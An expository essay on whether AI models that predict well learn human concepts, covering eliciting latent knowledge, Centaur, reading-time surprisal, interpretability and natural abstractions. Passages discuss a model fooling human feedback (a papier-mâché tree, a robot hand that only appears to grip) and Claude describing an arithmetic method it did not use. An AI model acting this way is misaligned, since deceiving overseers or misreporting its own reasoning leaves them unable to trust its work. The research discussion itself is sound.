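Here the AI draws its own conclusions from the video, and a map c translates them into the human's terms. In a video of the fibreglass oak on a windy day, all the leaves flutter at the same rate. In the human's model, the wind explains this, so HumanAnswer is that there is a tree. The AI infers from its own model that the leaves are nylon, c translates that into a history containing a fake tree, and IntendedAnswer is that there is no tree.

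There is, however, another way to get from the AI's model to the human's. Start with one of the AI's histories, work out what video it would produce, and ask what the human would infer from that video:

c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

When the evidence is accurate, c and c\* give much the same result. For a good fake, c gives a fake tree and c\* gives a real one. Christiano worried that c\* may be simpler, because it needs only the two world-models, while c must be learned in addition to them and could be very complicated. A system trained to answer people's questions might then learn c\*, the wrong map. He called this comparison shaky. The AI's model and c together come close to determining the human's model, so learning c could save some of the work of learning W.

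He also noticed that c\* would behave oddly if the wind slowly turned the fake until a seam came into view. Under c it would be a fake throughout, but under c\* it would change from a real tree to a fake when the seam showed. A training method might penalise jumps like this if there were a way to tell which of the AI's histories are close to one another, but Christiano found no reliable way to do that without relying on c\* itself.

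Even a perfect c would not supply the refined concept, because it translates into S, the set of histories the human can conceive of now. It would correct a person about the fibreglass, but it could not settle the case of the banana plant for someone who has no idea that trunks differ inside. It also loses anything S cannot represent. For a human who has never heard of bacteria, a history in which bacteria make Alice sick becomes one in which she gets sick unpredictably. Christiano came to think this loss is usually tolerable, because events people cannot conceive of matter to them only through consequences they can conceive of. He worried more about misleading evidence than about missing concepts.

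The problem of missing concepts still has no general solution. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a formal study of how to get an AI to report what it knows, assumes that developers and AI share the same variables. It leaves open what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable with no counterpart in the AI's model. A more practical approach is to look for signs that a concept is missing. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study cases where a hidden concept makes the relations between known concepts impossible to reconcile, as bacteria might for someone classifying illnesses by their symptoms. They report detecting such conflicts by comparing human concepts with the representations of real language and vision models.

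### Understanding the question is not enough

Language models understand English well, but Gao argues that clearly asking for what is actually a tree, rather than what looks like one, is not enough. Gao imagines a person sitting in a room beside a computer that simulates every molecule in a scene to determine what a camera will record. You ask the person whether the object in the scene is actually a tree. Explaining the question more carefully would not help, because they already understand it. To answer, they would have to search a vast list of molecules for the ones that make up the object and work out whether those form living cells and wood.

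Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, makes the same point about a forest. A molecule-level model of a forest contains all the information about its trees, but it doesn't identify which parts of the model represent the trees. The model can predict accurately without that further information.

Many people still feel that "the actual thing" ought to be simple to specify, and Gao reports a supporting argument by Collin Burns. Burns argues that a fairly short list of correct answers to questions beyond human knowledge, which at the time included whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, would distinguish what is true from what people think is true. Gao accepts that a short specification may exist, but replies that it can require an enormous amount of computation, since a very hard problem may take no longer to state than an easy one. A neural network has to carry out that computation. If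 its training never required the translation, it may not have learned to do it, and it could then understand the request and still be unable to answer.

The simulation is an extreme case, though, because it never summarises anything. A real network has far too little capacity to follow molecules, so it has to summarise heavily. Wentworth observes that networks trained for prediction often represent trees simply, with one neuron or one direction among their activations. The example proves that good prediction is possible without a concept of trees, but it doesn't show that trained networks lack one.

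### Feedback from a person who can be fooled

A reader of Gao's post accepted the argument for models trained purely to predict, but not for models that act in the world and learn from a person's reactions. The reader argued that if such a model is told to cut down a tree and gets approval only when the right thing falls, it must learn how human words attach to real objects. Gao replied that the approval comes from the same procedure as before. If the model swapped the tree for a papier-mâché copy and the person did not notice, the feedback would be the same.

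*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it was gripping the ball and approved. Lang and Forré propose treating the approval as a judgement of what people believed had happened. If they approved because they thought the hand was holding the ball, then they want it to hold the ball.

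In their formal version, each outcome has a list of features that are present, λ, and a list that the person believes are present, ε. The person's feedback is the sum of the believed features, each multiplied by how much the person values it. The same sum over the real features gives what the person actually wants. In one example, a programmer reviews code for four features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A valid program has a security flaw that the reviewer misses, so λ is (1, 0, 0, 1) but ε is (0, 0, 0, 1). If the reviewer never spots a security flaw in any program, the feedback contains no information about such flaws, and a system could conclude that the reviewer likes them without contradicting any of the feedback.

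This changes if the reviewer notices the flaw in just one other program. Suppose that program is otherwise like the one above, and the reviewer gives it −3 where the first got 2. Given what the reviewer believed in each case, a system can subtract one score from the other and infer that a flaw is worth −5. It can then apply that value to the flaw the reviewer missed. So feedback from someone who is sometimes fooled can still reveal what they care about.

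But the system has to know what is in the program and what the reviewer believes is in it, both in terms of features the reviewer cares about. That comes close to assuming the pointers problem is solved. Lang and Forré relax the requirement by letting the system use its own features, provided a linear map can turn them into the reviewer's features and beliefs, and the feedback covers enough cases. They suggest building such a system from large pretrained models, but have not yet tested the idea.

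Gao is right, then, that live feedback does not *force* a model to learn the real concept, but the model might learn it anyway. Wentworth describes how this could happen with human values. Crude feedback may be consistent both with what people value and with the process that produced the feedback. If a network already has a simple representation of the values, using it could be easier than modelling the process. The feedback would have to be accurate enough to identify the values but too noisy to reveal its own quirks, and he admits that such feedback may not exist. He put the chance of success at 10 to 20 per cent, assuming that the network has the simple representation.

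How much this matters depends on what the system is for. Another reader suggested that fallible human concepts might be good enough for an honest assistant that helped build its successor and did not optimise too hard. Gao found that plausible, but said he was thinking of systems far beyond human ability, which would have much more scope to find the cases where human judgement fails.

### If some concepts are universal

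Gao allows that this problem might be avoidable, because some abstractions may be more universal than others. "Actually a tree" might then be useful in the model's own account, or easy to translate from it. With good enough supervision, translating that account might be simpler for the model than imitating the person's procedure. In Christiano's notation, c would be short. Gao says that a sizeable part of his remaining optimism rests on this possibility. *Natural Latents* (2025) develops the idea into formal conditions under which one agent's variables must be translatable into another's. But Gao also expects the ontologies of more capable models to move further from the human one.

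Trees may be a favourable example. In a comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky says he would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons inside an AI. He expects less agreement on concepts tied to action, and the least on concepts that depend on how the mind using them works, such as "easy to understand". *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), which begins with a human and a robot looking at the same tree, criticises work on the theory of shared concepts for reusing a few examples, such as dogs, trees and volumes of gas, and hardly ever dealing with friendship or beauty.

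One reader of that essay proposed adding chairs as an example. Stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common physically except that one person can sit on them. A model would have little use for the category unless it had to predict where people sit. It would then learn what people take to be a chair, including a cardboard replica that collapses under them.

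## Matching people's behaviour without matching their thinking

We can't tell from a model's correct predictions of where people will sit whether it picks out chairs the way they do. To check, some researchers record the pattern of a model's choices as well as its final score, while others trace its internal calculations. Researchers using each approach have found models that reach the same answers as people by methods people don't seem to use, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the model's training.

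### Equal scores, different routes

Many websites ask visitors to prove they are human by clicking every picture that contains a certain object. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave puzzles like this to people and AI agents, and the two groups did about equally well. But they differed in the order of their clicks and in how often they switched rows or columns of the grid, and these differences reliably separated people from machines.

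The puzzles were among 30 tasks, mostly classic cognitive psychology tests that take less than a minute. Rmus and colleagues compared 97 people with 150 runs by agents, 50 each from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all leading models in 2025. The agents received screenshots and replied with actions, which software turned into clicks and key presses. For each task, the researchers recorded one overall score, such as accuracy or points won, and several *process features*, which are patterns that psychologists use to infer how someone does a task. In a memory test, these include whether people remember the start and end of a list better than the middle. In a gambling game, they include how often a player stays with a deck of cards after a win and leaves it after a loss.

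On 13 of the 30 tasks, the scores of people and agents did not differ significantly. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the two apart and measured their success by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen person as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen agent run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On those 13 tasks, classifiers that saw only the scores had an average AUC of 0.55, while classifiers that saw the process features reached 0.88. On the other 17 tasks, where the scores did differ significantly, the figures were 0.80 and 0.87.

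"Process" here still means behaviour, since nobody looked inside the agents. A difference in these features is good evidence of a difference in method, but a match would not prove the methods were the same, as Flanagan's two programs illustrate. Some of the difference may also come from the setup, because a person moves a mouse and sees a continuous display, while an agent sees one still image at a time.

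A more serious limitation is that these agents' developers had trained them to be useful assistants, and predicting people was only the first stage of that training. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the later stages using Psych-201, a collection of nearly 26 million responses from psychological experiments. Base models predicted the responses better than the assistants made from them in almost every comparison. Newer base models also predicted people better than older ones, while the gap between base model and assistant widened. So the agents' unusual click patterns don't tell us much about what prediction alone produces. A better test would use a model trained to predict people doing exactly this sort of task.

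### A model trained on ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built such a model, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned (trained further) Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments written out as text, with about 10.7 million choices by some 60,000 people. Each transcript contained the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. The training penalty was the usual cross-entropy loss, applied only to the words that recorded a person's choice.

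Centaur was tested on the choices of a tenth of the participants, who had been held back for this purpose. Its average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the option a person chose, while the psychologists' models gave 57 per cent. It did better than those models in all but one experiment.

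Centaur also predicted people's behaviour in experiments that were not in its training data. One experiment replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. Another used three slot machines, while the most similar training experiment used two. With three machines, Centaur's penalty was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the psychologists' model. Centaur also predicted people's answers to logic problems better than Llama did, even though the researchers had deliberately left that subject out of the training data.

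Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and reported two results beyond its predictions of people's choices. The first concerned response times. People generally take longer to respond when the outcome is more uncertain, so the researchers estimated each person's response time from the spread of Centaur's predicted probabilities. These estimates explained 87 per cent of the variation, compared with 75 per cent using Llama's probabilities. But the spread comes from the same probabilities that predict the choices, so a model that gets better at predicting choices could also get better at predicting response times without anything inside it that resembles deliberation.

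The second result came from brain scans of 94 people doing the spaceship task with a new story. The researchers fitted a linear regression from each model's activations to the activity in each brain region, and Centaur's activations predicted the scans better than Llama's. This is more direct evidence about representations, because the training data contained no brain scans. On scans of people reading unrelated sentences, however, the correlation improved by only 0.007. The method also relies on a fitted map, and the tests that tried to recover a known vision network from its behaviour showed that such a map can easily favour the wrong candidate.

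### Is Centaur doing the task?

A model can use people's earlier choices in a long experiment to help predict their later ones without understanding the experiment. For example, someone who has pressed the same key five times may well press it again. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat the psychologists' models even when its input didn't describe the task. On other tasks, it fell behind those models once the researchers removed the history of choices.

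Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a stricter version of this test on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J at every choice. Centaur still predicted people better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it was given only the choices. They concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

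Their own results limit that conclusion, because Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every comparison. The order to output J is also a doubtful test of a model meant to predict choices rather than follow orders. In the rest of the transcript, the participant plainly doesn't follow the order. Anyone asked to predict that participant's next choice would ignore it too, so Centaur's ignoring it doesn't show a failure of understanding.

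Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, separated the possibilities more carefully, using fourteen smaller models trained on the same data as Centaur. They divided the transcripts into instructions, stimuli, feedback and past choices. In the most informative test, they kept the choices and the general form of the sentences but replaced the details of the stimuli and feedback with generic placeholders. The models lost about three quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance, whereas a model that relied only on habits of choice would have lost little.

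They also shuffled the order of the trials, which made no difference when the trials were independent but did when a person's earlier responses had determined what came next. The unfamiliar placeholders may have misled the models as well as removing information, which would help explain the scores below chance. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that models trained this way use the content of the task, even if Centaur relies heavily on past choices in some experiments.

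A model can use the content without using it as a person does. Oh and Gobet write that their models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated", and they recommend the models as estimates of how predictable people are. They also found that models with similar accuracy on familiar experiments could differ a great deal on new ones. Eight of the models had average penalties between 0.509 and 0.537 on Psych-101, but between 0.788 and 1.033 on eighteen experiments from outside the training data. The eight had not all learned the same thing, and the difference was not visible in their scores on the familiar experiments.

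### Predicting the next choice and playing the whole game

Centaur's main scores come from predicting each choice given the person's real history up to that point. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that a very bad theory of behaviour can do well on this measure. Suppose someone plays two slot machines for 100 rounds. The first machine pays more often until round 50, when the odds reverse without warning. The player starts on the first machine and switches to the second for good after a few losses following the reversal. A model that always gives a 95 per cent probability to the player repeating their last choice will be badly wrong once and right 98 times. Its average penalty is 0.08, compared with 0.69 for tossing a coin. But if the same model plays the game itself, it switches machines about once every twenty rounds, regardless of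 the payouts.

So Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play, feeding its own choices back to it. After the odds reversed, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched from the first machine. Llama predicted the choices less accurately but adapted more like the target when it played. The target was a standard learning model rather than people, which weakens this part of the evidence. They used human data for another slot-machine game, the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left to benefit from what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played, it did not explore more when more rounds were left.

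That last finding seems to conflict with the original paper. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task, and reported that it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. But the two groups measured different things. Psychologists designed the task to test whether players respond to the number of rounds left, and a player who doesn't can still have a total reward and a fitted exploration score similar to people's.

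Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur in situations further from ordinary experiments. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people manage about seven, and they could prompt it to respond in one millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they argue that the model lacks the most basic constraints on human thinking. The memory result is more informative because nothing in Centaur's design makes it forget, since all the digits remain in its input. When it predicts that a person will forget something, it must have learned that pattern from the data, while the person forgets because their memory is limited. The difference becomes obvious in experiments that go beyond what the data covered.

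Some critics object more generally that prediction was the wrong goal. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and note that the same method could fit data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly criticises Centaur's creators for assuming, without argument, that performing like humans is enough to make a model human-like. Binz agreed in a New York Times interview (2025) that Centaur does not yet provide a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". He hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories.

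The original paper gives an example of how this could work. People chose between two products after seeing ratings of each from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used a language model to generate a hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. They turned this into a simple formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the formula did not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A formula that blended the two rules, instead of switching between them, fitted the data as well as Centaur. The comparison gave psychologists a better hypothesis, but it does not show whether Centaur blends the same two rules.

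### Better at text, worse at readers

Unlike Centaur, which trains on people's choices, ordinary language models train on people's writing. For years psychologists used them to study reading by measuring *surprisal*, or how unexpected a word is. A word's surprisal is also the model's training penalty for that word. People tend to read predictable words faster, so if a model's predictions resemble a reader's, its surprisal should help predict how long the reader spends on each word. Researchers measure reading time by tracking eye movements or by having people press a key to reveal each word. They then check how much adding surprisal improves a statistical model of those times.

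Until about 2022, language models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, explain that this relationship has reversed with more powerful models. They compared models of many sizes and amounts of training on two sets of reading data, one containing stories and expository articles and the other newspaper editorials. In both, the fit to reading times first improved and then worsened as the models got better at predicting the next word. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler had earlier found that the fit was best at around two billion tokens of training text, whereas Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion words.

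Oh and Linzen think the newer models are superhuman at predicting text, and they attribute this to two kinds of memory. The first is long-term memory for facts and phrases. Many readers don't know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. Suppose such a reader would give "Tupelo" a probability of 1 per cent, while a language model gives it 95 per cent. The surprisal is 4.6 for the reader but only 0.05 for the model, so the model's surprisal doesn't predict that the reader will slow down. Consistent with this, larger models underestimate people's difficulty with proper names more than smaller ones do. Another study found that some training on biology or physics textbooks made a model better at predicting how experts in those subjects read, but too much made it worse.

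The second is short-term memory. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, keeps every earlier word in its input available, whereas human memory fades. When a passage repeats, a model can assign probabilities near one to the repeated words. People predict them less accurately, and their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered the passage word for word. Models also have little trouble with sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. Readers often have to start again, perhaps because they have settled on one structure, while a model may be able to consider several at once.

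If memory is the problem, restricting it should help, and there is some evidence that it does. Models fit reading times better when researchers make them attend more to recent words or give them only a few recent words. Oh and Linzen also suggest training models on an amount of text closer to what a child might experience by age twelve, which is 100 million words or fewer, and making them forget facts that most readers don't know. They propose a training penalty that gives partial credit for words with similar meanings, so that a model that hasn't reliably learned Elvis's birthplace would spread probability over many cities. Another option is recurrent networks, which must compress everything they have read into a summary of fixed size.

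They acknowledge that most of the evidence is correlational, and call for experiments that test what each reader knows and remembers. Even if they are right about the causes, the result is more about memory than about concepts. Someone who looks up Elvis's birthplace will expect "Tupelo" as strongly as the model does, without learning a new concept. The reversal also follows from what the models are trained to predict, which is what the writer wrote, and the writer of a sentence about Elvis knew where he was born. Matching readers' expectations is a separate goal, which the models happened to approach while getting better at predicting text.

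### How Claude adds two numbers

Memory limits and patterns of choice are indirect evidence of how a system works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic directly examined the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated parts of the network with more interpretable components, called features, and traced how these features affect one another and the model's answer.

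One example is 36 + 59. At school, children learn to add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1 and then add the tens. Claude instead uses parallel paths. One estimates the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. Another uses only the final digits and works like an entry in a memorised table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they determine the answer. If the first path narrows the total to between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5.

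But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1. They think Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the sum inside the network. Its description is a good prediction of what a person would say about the problem, but it doesn't accurately describe what Claude did.

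The finding is a reason for caution about comparing people with models by the reasons they give. In *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources and justified their ratings. The models often agreed with people, but their justifications drew on patterns in language, while people's referred to facts and experience. He infers that the models and people reach their judgements differently. He may be right, but if a model can say it carried a digit when it didn't, its stated reasons are weak evidence either way. People's accounts of their own thinking are often unreliable too.

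The addition study shows that a model can give a correct answer and a familiar explanation while using an unfamiliar method. Comparing scores could not have shown this, because it doesn't examine the model's internal steps. However, the study covers only one model and a simple kind of problem, and Lindsey and colleagues say their technique gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The method is also not very alien. People estimate totals and check their last digits too, though seldom both at once, and any numerate person can follow how the two combine. In this case, the model's process differs from ours, but most of the concepts it uses are ones we already have.

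### How far imitation changes the process

A defender of Centaur could accept all these findings and still argue that training on human choices makes a model's process partly like ours. The best evidence for this comes from the second half of the study by Rmus and colleagues. Two of its four authors, Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, had also worked on Centaur. Rmus and the other two authors are at a company called Proof of Human.

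They compared models on three of their tasks that were easy to write out as text. In the Information Sampling Task, players pay to reveal numbers before deciding which of two rows is higher. In the Iowa Gambling Task, they choose among four decks of cards with different risks, and in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, they work out a hidden rule that changes without notice. For each process feature, the researchers measured the distance between the model's average and the human average in standard deviations.

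They also fine-tuned five models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on data from these tasks. One version learned to predict each human choice. The other had an extra penalty for unusual patterns over a whole game:

L = cross-entropy loss + λ · Σ wₖ · ((fₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Here fₖ is the model's value for process feature k, μₖ and σₖ are the human mean and standard deviation, and λ and wₖ set how much the features count. If a model has just picked deck C and has a 30 per cent chance of picking it again, that 0.30 goes into its score for repeating itself. The extra penalty helps because small errors in predicting single choices can add up to an odd pattern over a whole game.

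| Model | Average distance | Wisconsin Card Sorting | Iowa Gambling | Information Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | 0.48 | 3.32 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | 1.38 | 0.56 | 1.26 |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Five models trained on choices in the same task | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Five models trained on choices and process features in the same task | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
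| Five models trained on choices in a different task | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Five models trained on choices and process features in a different task | 0.66 | 1.02 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

Centaur's average distance from people is less than half that of the closest assistant, even though it wasn't explicitly trained to match the features being compared. Claude was closer to people on card sorting, a task that Namazova and colleagues note was missing from Centaur's training. Binz and colleagues (2026) also found that Centaur predicts people better than its base model does on new tasks, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. So imitation does seem to reproduce some of the human pattern, including in experiments Centaur wasn't trained on.

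Such a match can be shallow even when models are trained directly on process features. These models' average distance of 0.22 is the best in the table, but it rose to 0.36 on features left out of training. Models trained only on choices scored 0.38 on those features, so almost all the advantage was gone even within the same task. On a different task, the advantage disappeared completely. Some benefit of training on human data may have carried over to the different task, because the smallest model's distance fell from 0.86 to 0.63 or 0.73, depending on the method.

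People bring the same memory and attention to all three games, so the same limits shape their play in each. If a model had acquired those limits by learning one game, it should have shown them in another without further training. On card sorting, the models trained on another game were still about one standard deviation from the human average, regardless of training method.

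## The case that good prediction leads to shared concepts

Training models on human choices in one game did little to make them play another game the way people do. The case for shared concepts rests on people and models having to predict the same world, so it doesn't require imitation to carry over in this way. Its supporters argue that this world has only a few good summaries, that people's concepts are mostly among them, and that any good enough learner will find them too. If they are right, something about training does favour human concepts, and the weakest premise in the argument that accurate models probably think differently from us, that nothing in training favours those concepts, is false.

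### What makes a summary natural

A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but someone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only one number, the angle through which the gear has turned. Wentworth built a general hypothesis on examples like this in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). An abstraction, in his sense, is a summary that keeps whatever information about a system is relevant "far away" from it and drops the rest. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes three claims:

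- For most physical systems, this summary is far smaller than a full description.
- These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- A wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Physics gives some support to the first claim. When balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their positions grows until knowing the original positions no longer helps you predict the later ones. Only the total energy, the number of balls and the size of the box stay fixed. An observer elsewhere can rely only on these quantities, whatever kind of mind it has. This is the basic reason to expect different learners to settle on the same summary.

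Wentworth and David Lorell prove a version of the third claim in *Natural Latents*. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know Λ, seeing one part tells you nothing more about the other.
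- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). You can work out Λ from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in any corner, and once you know that reading, studying the molecules in one corner doesn't help you predict those in another.

Suppose Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, meaning that it fully explains how the two parts are related. Then Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Bob's variable contains all the information the two parts share. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it can be computed from either part, so it belongs to that shared information and Bob's variable determines it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice has no guarantee unless she can compute hers from each.

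The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other, compared with 1 bit for a single fair toss. The theorem then implies that anyone who thinks in terms of the coin's exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

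Natural latents don't always exist, because they require the two parts to share something that each part reveals almost exactly. Even when Bob's variable determines Alice's, Bob may never have worked hers out, just as Gao's molecular simulation contained a tree without identifying it.

Applying the theorem to real networks requires the further premise that learners compress. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the relation between the parts, so a network with limited capacity to pass information along should tend to represent it. It also contains all the information that every part provides, which makes it useful to a network that can't rely on any single input. Wentworth and Lorell offer both points as intuitions, and most of the case for convergence in practice depends on them.

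### Useful concepts and unique ones

One reader of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* accepted that useful summaries exist but doubted that there is only one for each purpose. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who picture a third island to one side of their route and track its position against the stars. Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, though it is sometimes imaginary. The navigators found bird's-eye charts equally hard to follow. People with the same kind of brain can therefore use different methods to predict where a boat is.

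Wentworth replied that a mind's needs affect which natural abstractions it uses. People on an equatorial island may never need the concept of snow. But he thinks natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so a mind could lack the concept of snow but could not have a slightly different concept in its place. He points out that people learn what a word means from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among countless similar meanings. His reply fits the example of snow better than that of navigation, where the two groups use different concepts for the same task.

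Justice is a harder case than trees. A reader argued that a concept can be recovered from the world only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes, and that ideas of justice also depend on social instincts with a long, accidental evolutionary history. But the same reader noted that an unnatural concept becomes natural once enough influential agents use it, and Wentworth agreed. Chairs may be an example. People build, sell and write about them as a group, so knowing that something is a chair helps predict events far from it.

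The best argument for shared concepts in a model trained on human writing may be that people's categories help cause the text it learns from. Learning those categories therefore helps the model predict the text, even if no one could arrive at them from physics alone. But the model needs to learn the categories as people apply them, including their mistakes.

### Do separately trained models agree?

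Other researchers have looked for convergence by comparing the internal representations of trained models. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Under the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and better models recover more of that world.

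To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model receives the pictures and the language model receives the captions. For each item, the researchers find its k nearest neighbours among each model's representations and count how many neighbours the two lists share. The average share is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Here is an invented example with six items and k = 2:

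| Item | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red rose | Dahlia, red bus | Dahlia, oak | 1 |
| Dahlia | Rose, oak | Rose, oak | 2 |
| Oak | Dahlia, rose | Rose, dahlia | 2 |
| Red bus | Tram, rose | Tram, bicycle | 1 |
| Tram | Bus, bicycle | Bus, bicycle | 2 |
| Bicycle | Tram, bus | Bus, tram | 2 |

The models share 10 of 12 neighbours, a score of 0.83. They differ only where the vision model puts the rose and the bus together because both are red. Unrelated models would score 0.40 on average, since each item has five possible neighbours and each list contains two of them. The score doesn't measure distances, so two models could get a perfect 1 even if one put the flowers much closer together than the other did.

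Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks were also more similar to each other. They then found that language models that predicted text better were more similar to vision models. But the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16. This means that, across 1,024 items, the two models shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong or weak agreement.

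They suggest three causes. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer adequate representations to choose from, a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best one, and networks prefer simple solutions, more strongly as they grow. They also prove convergence in an idealised world for models that learn to tell things that occur together from things paired at random. In such a model, the product of two items' representations comes to equal, apart from a constant, their *pointwise mutual information*:

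PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

Suppose roses appear in 1 per cent of scenes, thorns in 2 per cent, and both together in 0.5 per cent. They occur together 25 times as often as they would by chance, so their PMI is log 25, or about 3.2. If a picture and a sentence each captured everything about a scene, the PMI would be the same for pictures and text, and models trained on either would end up with the same geometry. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

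### How much agreement survives correction

The link between performance and similarity depends heavily on how similarity is measured. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that in the original work the link was limited to the nearest-neighbour score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain part of the reason. Many other measures give higher scores to models with more numbers in each representation, even when the models are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to get a high score by chance.

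Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and rerunning the whole analysis each time. Any similarity that remained had to be due to chance. They then rescaled the real scores to count only similarity above this chance level. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, a popular measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. They concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry or on the distances between neighbours.

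In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) think this is the wrong distinction. They connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models shared. This tests large-scale structure but, like the nearest-neighbour score, ignores exact distances. More capable models agreed more on this test too, even after the same correction. The agreement weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. So models seem to converge far more on which things are related, both nearby and across the whole set, than on how closely they are related.

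A more damaging criticism is that the comparison used too few items. In a set of only 1,024, a picture of a car may have the same neighbours in both models simply because the set contains few other cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set to 15 million, and the score for ten neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger set, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger test is severe but not impossible.

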